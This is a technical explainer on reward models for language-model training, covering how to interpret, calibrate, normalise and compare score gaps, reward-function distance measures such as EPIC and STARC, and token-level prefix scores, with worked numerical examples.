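Hong and colleagues traced the growth to the hidden states. A gap is the product of the length of the head's weight vector, the distance between the two responses' hidden states, and how closely the direction of their difference matches that of the weight vector. The weight vector's length was still near its initial value of 1 after training, but the distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses had grown steadily. The variance of that distance also grew, with a long tail of pairs ending up very far apart. The researchers blame this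 spread for overoptimization, in which a reward model keeps improving on familiar data but not on new data.

Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds a penalty to the loss:

λ × (average of all the scores in the batch)².

In their experiments, the penalty made the lengths of the hidden states vary much less, and differ less between familiar and unfamiliar text. The reason is less clear than their explanation suggests. They write that the penalty pulls on each response in proportion to its own score, which would limit outliers. But differentiating the formula shows that the pull is the same for every response and proportional to the batch's average score. A batch with scores of 10 and −10 incurs no penalty, so any effect on the gaps must be indirect.

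The gains in accuracy are also mixed. With the strongest penalty the researchers tried on an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle differences, rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on hard pairs but fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy ones. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 70.0%. The case for the penalty is stronger in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained one policy against an ordinary reward model and another against a regularized one, then scored both policies' outputs with a third reward model that stood in for true preferences. Those scores levelled off halfway through training with the ordinary model but kept rising with the regularized one.

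Two reward models can be equally accurate and still spread their scores differently. Lin and colleagues trained three Bradley-Terry models on the same pairs with different random seeds. The average gap on held-out pairs was 1.45, 1.57 and 1.46, and accuracy stayed between 74.3% and 74.9%. Replacing the all-or-nothing labels with soft ones, which set the target probability slightly below 100%, shrank the average gap by 10% to 18% and changed accuracy by a tenth of a point or less. A gap of 2 can therefore mean something slightly different in each training run, so each model needs its own temperature.

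### Agreement and strength of preference

Even a perfectly calibrated gap measures how many labelers would choose a response, not how much they care. Suppose two replies are identical except that one has a typing error, and 98 labelers in 100 prefer the clean version. The gap should be 3.9, even if hardly any of them mind the error much. If 60 labelers in 100 strongly want a blunt answer to a question about a diagnosis, and the other 40 just as strongly want a gentle one, the gap should be only 0.4. It would also be 0.4 if all 100 were nearly indifferent and each chose the blunt answer 60% of the time.

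The Bradley-Terry model treats agreement among raters as a sign of a strong preference because it assumes that every choice has the same amount of noise. A typing error breaks that assumption because people judge it with almost no noise.

Kaufmann and colleagues try to infer how strong a preference is from other signals, such as how quickly a labeler answered. A fast answer may indicate a strong preference, but some people are fast in general, so the ResponseRank method compares signals only within a group, such as one labeler's answers. It ranks the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to put its score gaps in the same order. Each ranking ends with an extra item whose value is fixed at zero, which pushes every gap to be positive, so that the chosen response scores higher. When a group has only one comparison, the loss is exactly the Bradley-Terry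 loss.

The effect is easiest to see with two comparisons. If the stronger preference gets a gap of 1.7 and the weaker one 0.5, the probability of the correct ranking is

exp(1.7) / (exp(1.7) + exp(0.5) + 1) × exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + 1) ≈ 0.42.

Swapping the two gaps lowers it to 0.17, although both chosen responses still score higher than the rejected ones. The ordinary loss would be the same either way.

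In simulations where the true values were known, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% of the data to match the accuracy of ordinary training. The researchers also tested it on real text using MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each comparison, and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 across 30 random seeds. Using agreement among the four labelers as the signal raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. Using the labelers' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Response time did poorly, perhaps because the recorded time included filling in ratings and justifications.

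These results are a good reason to collect several labels per pair. They provide much less evidence about strength of preference, because the signal that worked was agreement among labelers, which a Bradley-Terry gap already represents. The two signals that might have distinguished a strong preference from a widely shared one added little or nothing. For now, a large gap is evidence that most labelers would choose the higher-scoring response, but not that they would find it much better.

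### When the choice of responses changes the scores

The theorem that the best-fitting scores depend on the sampled responses when preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry form rests on a property of the best fit, which *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* derives. Suppose each comparison involves two responses drawn at random from a distribution π. With unlimited data, the derivative of the average log-likelihood with respect to the score of response z is

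π(z) × (real average win rate of z − predicted average win rate of z),

where both averages are over opponents drawn from π. At the best fit the derivative is zero, so the reward model gets every response's average win rate right. It can still get individual pairings wrong.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose the fitted model mispredicts how often y beats y′, and we collect the data again with y′ appearing more often. The mispredicted pairing now counts for more in y's average win rate, so the old scores no longer match that average and the best-fitting scores must change.

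A cycle is the clearest example, and it can arise even if every labeler is consistent. Three labelers rank three responses, best first, as 3-1-2, 2-3-1 and 1-2-3. Two of the three labelers prefer response 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. The table gives the best-fitting scores, shifted so that they average zero, for three ways of sampling the responses.

| Sampling shares of 1, 2 and 3 | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Predicted share choosing 1 over 2 |
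|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| ¼, ¼, ½ | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 42% |
| ½, ¼, ¼ | 0 | −0.17 | 0.17 | 54% |

The real share of labelers who prefer response 1 to response 2 is 67% in every row. When response 3 is common, response 2's score rises because it beats response 3, and response 1's score falls because it loses to response 3, so the model ranks 2 above 1. No temperature can correct the second row, because the gap has the wrong sign. Collecting more data in the same proportions would reproduce the error.

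The theorem guarantees that the scores move but doesn't give the size of the change. If the Bradley-Terry model is nearly right, the change is small, and the cycle above is an extreme case. It is still a concern in practice because developers usually collect comparisons from one version of an assistant and then use the reward model on later versions, whose responses come in a different mix. Hong and colleagues measured how well an ordinary reward model's rankings agreed with those of the model that had supplied its labels. On new prompts, the rank correlation was 0.71 when the responses came from language models represented in the training data and 0.59 when they came from others. Their test can't separate the effect the theorem describes from ordinary errors on unfamiliar text, but both are reasons to calibrate on responses from the systems being compared.

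An alternative is to train a preference model, which takes both responses as input and outputs the probability directly. With enough data and a flexible enough network, it can represent the cycle exactly and does not depend on the sampling shares. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* notes that some dependence may remain when data is limited. A preference model also lacks the convenience of one score per response.

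### Labelers who want different things

When labelers disagree, the best fit ranks responses by how often they beat the others in the sample, with all the labelers pooled, because a higher score always goes with a higher average win rate. If every response is equally common, this ranking is the Borda count from voting theory, which can rank one response above another that most labelers prefer.

Suppose 60% of labelers rank three replies A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Reply A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. Reply B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so it averages 70%. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.3 above A and predict that 58% of labelers would choose B over A, although 60% would choose A. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A would score about 0.4 above B.

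The error in this example comes from giving each reply one score for everyone. It arises even though nobody is confused or careless and the preferences contain no cycle. A calibration curve might not reveal it, because mistakes on this pair can cancel out mistakes on others. Direct comparisons of A with B would reveal it, as would separate curves for each group of labelers if the data record who they are.

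When a reward model is trained on pooled preferences, a small score gap can have a large effect on the policy. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* describes three equally common types of people whose preferences together form a cycle. If one type becomes slightly rarer, one response scores slightly higher than the others, and a policy that only maximizes reward would give that response every time. If that type becomes slightly more common instead, the policy switches entirely to a different response. A KL penalty makes the change less abrupt, but a gap near zero may still reflect who happened to label the data.

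Some reward models output a distribution of scores instead of one number. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has a language model assign a probability to each rating on a fixed scale, and predicts a preference from the chance that one response's rating exceeds the other's. A wide distribution can signal uncertainty, and one with two peaks can represent two groups of labelers who disagree. But two peaks are evidence of two such groups only after someone has checked them against labels from identifiable people.

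### Reporting a gap

The two replies about ibuprofen answer the same prompt and were scored by the same reward model, so their gap of 1.5 can be converted into a probability. The uncorrected formula gave an 82% chance that the reply advising a visit to a pharmacist would be preferred. If the made-up calibration test above had been run on this reward model, T would be 1.7 and the prediction would fall to 71%.

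That figure needs a range because, with only 1,000 held-out pairs, T could plausibly lie anywhere between about 1.4 and 2.1, which puts the share between 67% and 74%. This range covers only the uncertainty about T. To see how much of the gap itself is due to chance, developers can retrain the model with several random seeds, fit a temperature to each version and compare the resulting probabilities. If the versions disagree about which reply is better, developers should report that disagreement too, before any average.

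A caption for the pair could then read, "About 71% of labelers like those in our test set would choose the first reply (67% to 74%, counting only uncertainty in the calibration)." The caption should also name the kind of prompts in the test set, because a temperature fitted on casual chat may be wrong for medical advice.

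## Comparing scores across prompts and across reward models

The gap between two scores under one prompt predicts how often labelers would choose one reply over the other. Across two prompts, the gap also includes the difference between two arbitrary offsets, and across two reward models it can include a difference in scale as well. Either comparison requires removing these differences first, and every method of doing so loses information or adds an assumption.

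### Scoring a whole vocabulary

Raw score levels differ enormously even between reward models that do the same job. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models, nine from the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard and one smaller model. Each model was given the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer. There were about 128,000 answers for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for models built on Google's Gemma 2.

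Exhaustive token search scores every possible one-token answer rather than a sample, so it is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. It doesn't extend to longer answers, because a Llama vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token answers. Most one-token answers are also things nobody would say in reply, such as word fragments, scraps of code and control characters.

The table gives the mean and variance of each model's scores over the tokens that all ten vocabularies share.

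| Reward model | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −30.4 | 12.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | −18.7 | 5.7 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | −14.2 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | −9.3 | 1.0 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | −6.8 | 2.6 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | −5.3 | 2.0 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | −0.1 | 0.03 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.03 | under 0.001 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.9 | 0.2 |
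| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 16.6 | 9.6 |

Skywork's two successive 27-billion-parameter reward models share a base model, but their average scores differ by 21 points. A cut-off of −20 would be three standard deviations above the first model's average and more than ten below the second's. This doesn't show that the first model is harsher, because the offset for this prompt is arbitrary. The variances are also hard to compare. The QRM models use quantile regression and ArmoRM combines several objectives, so their scores may not be in the log-odds units of the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

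### Agreement on order

Comparing the order of the answers avoids both problems. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, is the share of answer pairs that two models order the same way minus the share they order differently. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and adding an offset to a model's scores or multiplying them by a positive constant doesn't change it.

Every pair of models had a positive τ, but the values varied widely. In a second test, Christian and colleagues used over 7,000 topics from EloEverything, a website where visitors say which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. The models scored each topic as an answer to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept. The average τ between two models was 0.55, so they ordered about 78% of pairs of topics the same way. The average τ between a model and the website's visitors was 0.29, which corresponds to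 about 65% of pairs.

Agreement with the visitors fell to 0.19 among their hundred favourite topics and 0.08 among the hundred they liked least. It had to fall somewhat, because topics within each group are close together and small errors can change their order. But a decent overall correlation is still weak evidence that two rankings agree at the extremes, which is where best-of-n sampling selects its outputs.

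To find out why some models' rankings were more alike than others', the researchers regressed the correlations on similarity in base model, developer, size and position on RewardBench. Each predicted the correlations on its own. When the regression included all four, RewardBench position accounted for almost all of the effect, while base model had a small effect that missed the usual threshold for significance (p < 0.10). The best regression used these two and explained 80% of the variance.

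With only ten models, though, the regression can hardly separate the two. Every pair of models within two places of each other on the leaderboard also shares a base family, Gemma or Llama. In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues attribute just over a quarter of the variance in token-rank differences to the base model (R² = 0.27). They also provide better evidence than a regression on ten models can, by training reward models on a Gemma base and a Llama base with the same preference data and settings. The rankings of some groups of words still differed. Because they compared ranks, an offset or a difference in scale can't explain the result.

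### What each normalisation removes and destroys

Suppose a reward model gives four replies to prompt A scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03, and four replies to prompt B scores of −4, 0, 4 and 8. The table shows the results of applying five common methods to the best reply under each prompt.

| Recipe | Best reply to A | Best reply to B | Removes | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a reference reply's score (here, the worst reply's) | 0.03 | 12 | Offset | The reference's own quality |
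| Subtract the prompt's mean | 0.015 | 6 | Offset | The quality of the group as a whole |
| Subtract the mean, then divide by the prompt's standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.34 | Offset and scale | How far apart the replies are |
| Rank | 1st of 4 | 1st of 4 | Offset, scale and any other increasing transformation | All gap sizes |
| Average predicted win rate against the other three | 50.5% | 99.4% | Offset | Most differences among replies that beat nearly everything |

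**Subtracting a reference reply's score** gives r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref), which cancels the prompt's offset. The difference keeps the score's original unit, so for a Bradley-Terry model it is the log-odds that a labeler would choose the reply over the reference. If two replies to different prompts both have a difference of 2, about 88% of labelers should choose each one over its own reference.

Two replies to different prompts can each score 2 points above the reference reply without being equally good. Suppose the reference is always "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." On a request for a pasta recipe, even a poor recipe is better than the refusal. On a request for a stranger's home address, the refusal may be the best reply available, and a reply that scores 2 points higher might do so by revealing the address. Any error in the reference's score also affects every difference calculated for that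 prompt.

One way to compare scores across prompts is to subtract each prompt's mean score from the scores of its replies. Averaging over several replies reduces the effect of an error in any one score. If the scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 2, the mean of four has a standard error of 1. But the mean depends on who wrote the replies, so after subtraction the best of four terrible replies scores higher than the worst of four excellent ones.

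Centring scores can erase the difference someone wants to measure. If one assistant's replies to a prompt average 3 and another's average 1, subtracting each assistant's own mean gives both an average of zero. Subtracting the same mean from both sets of scores keeps the 2-point difference.

**Dividing by the prompt's standard deviation** turns both groups of scores in the example into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The scores no longer show that labelers would split almost evenly between the best and worst replies to A (50.7% to 49.3%) but would almost unanimously prefer the best reply to B over the worst.

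To compare reward models, it is better to divide each model's scores by one standard deviation than by a separate one for each prompt. Averaging the variances within the two prompts gives about 10, so the common divisor is 3.16, and the best replies score 0.005 and 1.90. This removes the model's overall scale but keeps the contrast between prompts. However, it assumes that both reward models should spread their scores for the same replies equally widely. If one model can hardly tell the replies apart, the division stretches its noise to match the spread of a model that can. With fresh labels for each model, dividing by its fitted temperature is better, because the unit then depends on people's choices.

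**Ranks and percentiles** need the fewest assumptions about the scores, and they are the natural choice when two reward models were trained with different losses. But both depend on the pool being ranked. A rank of 100 among 128,000 tokens is different from a rank of 100 among 256,000, and percentiles correct for the pool's size but not its contents. Christian and colleagues warn in the follow-up that such comparisons need care across tokenizers. When they compared a Gemma and a Llama language model, they used only the 82 nouns from their word list that were in both vocabularies.

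**Win rate against a fixed set.** Choose some replies to each prompt, keep them the same for every system under test, and average the predicted probability that a new reply beats each one:

W(x,y) = average over y′ in the set of σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)).

If the replies in the set score 0, 1 and 2, a reply scoring 3 has a predicted win rate of 85%, and a reply scoring 6 has a predicted win rate of 99%. Counting outright wins instead gives both 100%. The predicted win rate can therefore distinguish strong replies over a wider range of scores, but it depends on the scale. Doubling every score raises the 85% to 95%. The set should include some very good replies, or every decent system will have a win rate near 100%.

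All five recipes measure a reply against other replies to the same prompt, so they can't be used to compare the quality of an answer about medicine with that of an answer about tax law.

### The word "love" in two reward models

GRM-Gemma2-2B and GRM-Llama3.2-3B come from the same developer. As an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever, "love" scores 4.34 with the first and 2.28 with the second. Using the means and variances over the shared tokens,

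(4.34 + 5.28) / √1.96 ≈ 6.9 and (2.28 + 6.78) / √2.60 ≈ 5.6.

So "love" is 6.9 standard deviations above the average token for the Gemma-based model and 5.6 for the Llama-based one. This is fairer than comparing 4.34 with 2.28, but it still assumes that the average token is an equally bad answer for both models and that one standard deviation represents the same difference in quality for both.

Both assumptions are doubtful. Much of the bottom of the Llama-based model's ranking is fragments of computer code, while the bottom of the Gemma-based model's ranking is mostly slurs and words for violence. If the low scores for code widen the Llama-based model's distribution, they reduce the figure for "love" without changing the gap between "love" and any other sensible answer. Both distributions also have long right tails, so 5.6 standard deviations is less unusual than it would be under a bell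 curve.

The difference between the models also depends on spelling. In capitals, "LOVE" is 7.0 standard deviations above the mean for one model and 6.2 for the other, which narrows the difference from 1.3 to 0.8. Ranks depend on spelling too. Lower-case "love" is fourth for the Gemma-based model and sixteenth for the Llama-based one, but several of the tokens above it are variants of the same few words. If we merge spellings that differ only in capitals and spaces, "love" comes first for the Gemma-based model and second, behind "freedom", for the Llama-based one.

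Comparing the scores one reward model gives two answers requires none of these assumptions. The Llama-based model scores "freedom" 1.08 higher than "love", which the uncorrected formula converts to a 75% chance that a labeler would choose "freedom". That figure still needs checking, since the formula may be badly calibrated on one-word answers.

### The same responses under two prompts

One kind of comparison across prompts survives any offset. Take two responses, a and b, and score both under prompts x₁ and x₂. The quantity

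[r(x₁,a) − r(x₁,b)] − [r(x₂,a) − r(x₂,b)]

is the change in the gap between them when the prompt changes. Each bracket is a gap within one prompt, so both offsets cancel. Christian and colleagues make use of this structure when they rank tokens by the difference between their scores as "the best thing ever" and as "the worst thing ever". Changing the offsets would move every difference by the same amount and leave the ranking intact. The same holds when they rank tokens by the sum of the two scores.

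Their comparison of longer answers is less conclusive. They used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a search that repeatedly swaps tokens, to look for high- and low-scoring sequences under GRM-Gemma2-2B. The best three-token answer it found scored 8.3 for the "best" prompt and 4.6 for the "worst" prompt. They report that top answers to the "worst" prompt generally scored lower, but an offset of −3.7 under that prompt would be enough to produce this difference.

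The search also looked for the lowest-scoring answers, which allow a better test. They scored −12.4 for "best" and −12.5 for "worst", so the range was 20.7 points under the first prompt and 17.1 under the second. Because an offset can't change a range, the narrower one is some evidence that good answers to the "worst" prompt outscore nonsense by less, although the search may have missed the true extremes.

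### Centring and standardising during training

In early RLHF systems, centring usually meant subtracting one constant from every score, which leaves the differences between prompt offsets alone. Training can tolerate those differences for a simple reason. Policy-gradient methods multiply each reply's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and for an offset b(x) the average contribution is

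Σ π(y|x) · b(x) · ∇log π(y|x) = b(x) · ∇ Σ π(y|x) = b(x) · ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all replies y. The offset drops out on average but still adds noise. If every reply to a prompt scores about −30, each update lowers the probability of whichever reply the policy happened to write, and the errors cancel only over many samples.

Many developers now remove the offset at every update. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the policy writes a group of replies to each prompt, and each reply's reward becomes

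(score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

This is the third recipe in the table. It removes both the offset and the scale, so doubling every score no longer has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient β.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives groups A and B identical rewards. Training then separates replies scoring 2.00 and 2.03 as strongly as replies scoring −4 and 8, even though the first difference is probably noise. Implementations add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, but it is usually far too small to matter for group A, whose standard deviation is 0.011.

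With pass-or-fail rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. If one reply in eight passes, it gets a standardised reward of 2.6. If four in eight pass, each passing reply gets 1.0. Subtracting the mean alone would give 0.875 and 0.5. Some variants, including Dr. GRPO, drop the division because of this reweighting. A standardised reward in a training log shows only where a reply stood in its own group.

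### Collecting comparisons across prompts

Developers could collect comparisons that fix the offsets relative to one another instead of removing them. If a labeler compares a reply to prompt A with a reply to prompt B, that comparison connects two separate pieces of the comparison graph. Once every piece is connected, only one constant, shared by all prompts, remains undetermined.

Connecting 10,000 prompts takes at least 9,999 comparisons between responses to different prompts. If the pairs of prompts are chosen at random, it takes roughly 46,000, because some prompts go unchosen for a long time. A network that generalises well from prompt to prompt might need fewer.

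Sun and colleagues recommend these comparisons for a different reason. They expect them to produce more accurate labels. Two replies to one prompt from the same language model are often about equally good, and labelers make more mistakes on close calls. Replies to different prompts tend to be further apart in quality. Their analysis assumes that the true scores of replies to a prompt follow a normal distribution, and that the chance of a correct label rises with the gap between two scores according to the logistic function. If the scores have a variance of 1 and the labeler's sensitivity is also 1, about 67% of labels are correct for replies to the same prompt. If the average quality of replies also varies between prompts, with a variance of 3, the total variance is 4, and their formula gives 78% for comparisons across prompts.

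They tested the idea with six language models and two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. For each setting they collected 40,000 labels, either on pairs from the same prompt or on pairs drawn from anywhere in the dataset. They trained a reward model on the labels, used it to pick the best of 500 replies, and measured how good the chosen replies were. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better replies.

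The gain from cross-prompt labels depended on how much the same-prompt replies differed in quality. When the researchers paired the two middling replies out of ten, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt labels helped a great deal. When they paired the best reply with the worst, most of that advantage disappeared. Randomly chosen pairs had score differences close to those of the middling pairs, so cross-prompt labels may help a great deal in the more common case.

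These results are weaker evidence about score levels than they seem. Choosing the best of 500 replies to one prompt tests only the order of replies to that prompt. An existing "golden" reward model, rather than people, supplied both the labels and the final measurements, with noise added to the labels to imitate human error. If that model had learned only from comparisons within prompts, as most reward models do, its cross-prompt labels partly reflected its own arbitrary offsets.

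Wide gaps in reward make it easier to label the order correctly but, in theory, harder to learn the size of the gap. The error bound that Sun and colleagues derive for score differences includes the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the preference. This factor is 4 for an even split and 51 when 98% of labelers agree. They conclude that the replies compared should be fairly close in reward, which cross-prompt pairs are less likely to be.

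A harder problem is that people could mean different things by such a judgement. Asked to compare advice about ibuprofen with a limerick about a goat, one labeler might choose the reply that better fulfils its own request, another the one that does more good in the world, and a third the one they would rather read. Each interpretation would produce different offsets. People do answer strange comparisons when asked, and EloEverything has collected 1.8 million of them, including bike lanes against sliced bread. But the instructions given to labelers would determine what the resulting levels mean.

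One way to test whether the judgements share a scale with ordinary preferences is to check that the score gaps add up. If 73% of labelers choose reply A1 over B1 and 88% choose B1 over B2, the gaps are 1 and 2, so the gap between A1 and B2 should be 3 and about 95% should choose A1. A result well below that would suggest that labelers apply a different standard when the prompts differ.

### Distances between reward functions

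The raw scores of two reward models can be highly correlated across prompts even when the models rank the replies to each prompt in opposite orders. Suppose one model gives two replies to prompt A scores of 1 and 0, and two replies to prompt B scores of 11 and 10. Another model gives the same replies 0 and 1, then 10 and 11. The correlation over all four replies is 0.98 because both models score the replies to B ten points higher on average. After we subtract each prompt's mean, the correlation is −1.

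Researchers who work on robotics and games face a harder version of this problem, since potential shaping can move reward around at every step of a task. They could train a policy on each reward function and compare the policies' behaviour, but that is slow and can mislead. A reward that ranks three outcomes A, B, C and one that ranks them A, C, B both lead to A, until A becomes unavailable. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proposes comparing the rewards directly with a measure called EPIC, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It begins by putting each reward into a canonical form,

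C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)],

where the average E is over states S and S′ and actions A, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. If shaping has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the first two averages contribute −γΦ(s′) and +Φ(s), which cancel it, and the leftover constants cancel one another. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for rewards that are exact opposites.

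When a chatbot writes its whole reply in one action, no reward follows the reply, so the first average is zero. The last average is a constant, which does not affect the correlation. That leaves the score minus the average score under that prompt. In the four-reply example, the distance is 0.1 on raw scores and 1 on canonical ones.

This simplification works only if the average is over plausible replies to the prompt. EPIC, taken literally, draws actions without regard to the state, so it would score replies to cooking questions as answers to questions about tax. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) identified the same weakness in robotics, where EPIC requires the reward for impossible events such as a robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward has no training data for such events, so its values for them can be arbitrary. The paper's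 alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to draw plausible next states. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did.

DARD's remedy only partly works when applied to text token by token. The environment model is perfect, since adding a token to a text always produces the longer text. But DARD samples actions widely, and adding random tokens to a sentence soon produces gibberish, which is possible but just as unlike the reward model's training data.

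*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) offers a family of measures with stronger guarantees. A STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metric puts each reward into canonical form, divides it by its overall size, and measures the distance between the results. One of the paper's canonical forms subtracts the value of the current state under some fixed policy from the reward and adds the discounted value of the next state. For the one-action chatbot, this gives the reply's score minus the average score of replies from that policy. This is the second recipe in the table, except that the user must name the policy whose replies supply the mean.

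The guarantees concern regret, the reward lost under one reward function by optimising another. EPIC gives an upper bound on regret for optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that their measure gives both upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret over all pairs of policies, and that any other measure that gives both bounds must agree with theirs up to constant factors. They also argue that EPIC gives neither bound under their definition of regret.

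Such bounds offer little reassurance for language. EPIC's upper bound is

16 · K · ‖R‖ · distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the reward. K is large enough that K times the probability of each transition in the comparison set is at least its probability under the optimal policies. There are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token replies in a Llama vocabulary. Unless the comparison set resembles what the optimal policies write, K will be so large that the bound allows any loss at all. Counting each token as a step makes matters worse, because developers usually don't discount rewards within a reply, and with γ = 1 the bound is infinite.

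Sparse coverage is a problem even in much smaller environments. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) describes a grid of 100 squares with at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. An agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC and DARD both become unreliable when most of the transitions they average over are missing. STARC's value functions take a lot of computation in long tasks, though for whole replies an average over sampled scores is enough. The researchers' measure adds further averages to make better use of the available transitions. They tested it on games, simulated robots and hospital records, but not on chat.

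All these measures also ignore scale, which matters in KL-penalised training. The distance between a reward function and twice that function is zero, but doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β. Developers who replace a reward model with another at distance zero from it may therefore still have to change β.

Kaufmann and colleagues provide the Pearson Distance Correlation, which compares only the sizes of score gaps. It correlates the absolute gaps in one set of scores with those in another, ignoring which item in each pair scored higher. Two reward models with reversed rankings can therefore get a perfect 1, so the correlation should be used with a measure of whether the rankings agree. For chat, both replies in each pair should answer the same prompt, or the gaps will include differences between the prompts' offsets.

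Two reward models being compared should score the same replies to the same prompts, including some replies from policies trained against each model. An evaluator can then centre the scores by prompt and report, for each kind of prompt, the correlation and the share of reply pairs that both models order the same way. High agreement doesn't show that either model is right. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* suggests that larger clusters of similar reward models are more likely to be correct, because several methods arrived at a similar result. That reasoning requires the methods to be independent, and reward models that share a base model and much of their training data are not.

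## Reading a token map from a reward model

A token map covers one response to one prompt, so it avoids most of the problems that offsets cause when comparing scores across prompts. Its weakness is that the usual training sets no target for scores partway through a response. A map is more informative if developers trained the reward model to score unfinished text, or if someone made the map by changing words and rescoring the whole response.

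### Levels and changes

A prefix score is the output of the reward model's head at a given token, so it covers the response only up to that point. A level map colours each token by its prefix score. A change map colours each token by how much the prefix score rose or fell from the previous token.

The changes would add up to the final score, but the first token has no earlier score to subtract. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, assumes that an empty response scores zero, so the first token's change includes the whole prompt offset. Adding 4 to every score under a prompt then shifts every colour on a level map but only the first token's colour on a change map, so it is safer to leave that token uncoloured.

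A response enters the Bradley-Terry loss only through the score at its last token. Suppose two reward models read the same three-token reply.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, prefix score | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model A, change | | +1 | +1 |
| Model B, prefix score | 5 | −4 | 3 |
| Model B, change | | −9 | +7 |

Both models give the reply a final score of 3, so the loss is the same for both, whatever the other response in the pair. Yet the second token gets opposite colours from the two models, on a level map and on a change map alike. (The difference between the models is a case of potential shaping.)

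*A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses may assign any value to a partial one. In the paper's extreme example, the score is zero at every token until the last, where it takes its final value. Training still shapes the hidden states at earlier tokens, because the last token's hidden state depends on them.

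The theorem describes what the loss permits, but a trained network's prefix scores may still be somewhat informative. Rashid and colleagues study methods that steer a language model by adding a prefix score to the log-probability of each candidate token. On summaries of Reddit posts, steering with an ordinary reward model raised the average reward, measured by a separate reward model, from −0.11 with plain sampling to 1.57. Part of that gain may come from always picking the top-scoring token instead of sampling. Steering with a reward model trained on partial responses, with tokens picked the same way, gave 2.06. On chat prompts, the two kinds of reward model did equally well.

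### A harmless sentence, token by token

Lambert used an off-the-shelf reward model to score a sentence one token at a time, and published the results in *Why reward models are key for alignment* on Interconnects. The changes in the last column are calculated from the scores.

| Token added | Prefix score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1.34 | |
| love | 1.15 | −0.19 |
| to | 2.17 | +1.02 |
| walk | −0.39 | −2.56 |
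| the | 0.18 | +0.56 |
| dog | 2.31 | +2.13 |
| , | 1.62 | −0.69 |
| what | −0.20 | −1.82 |
| do | 1.26 | +1.46 |
| you | 2.38 | +1.12 |
| like | 1.18 | −1.20 |
| ? | 1.30 | +0.12 |

A change map would give "walk" the deepest red in the sentence and "dog" the deepest green. A level map would show "walk" and "what" as the only words with negative scores. Lambert found no clear reason why certain scores were higher. The root-mean-square change from one token to the next is about 1.4 points, more than the sentence's final score. Lambert also reports that developers commonly give truncated responses much less weight in reinforcement learning, because the rewards for those responses vary wildly.

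One sentence and one model are weak evidence, but Nikulkov also ran a large test on about 80,000 preference pairs, with a tenth held out. The reward models were built on six sizes of Qwen3, a family of open language models, and on Llama 3.1 8B. For each held-out pair, Nikulkov checked whether the preferred response scored higher at its last token and whether it already scored higher halfway through. The "coherent" columns show results for reward models trained with a method the next part explains.

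| Base model | Ordinary, whole response | Ordinary, first half | Coherent, whole response | Coherent, first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 84.2% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% | 86.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 50.4% | 89.7% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 90.4% | 74.3% |
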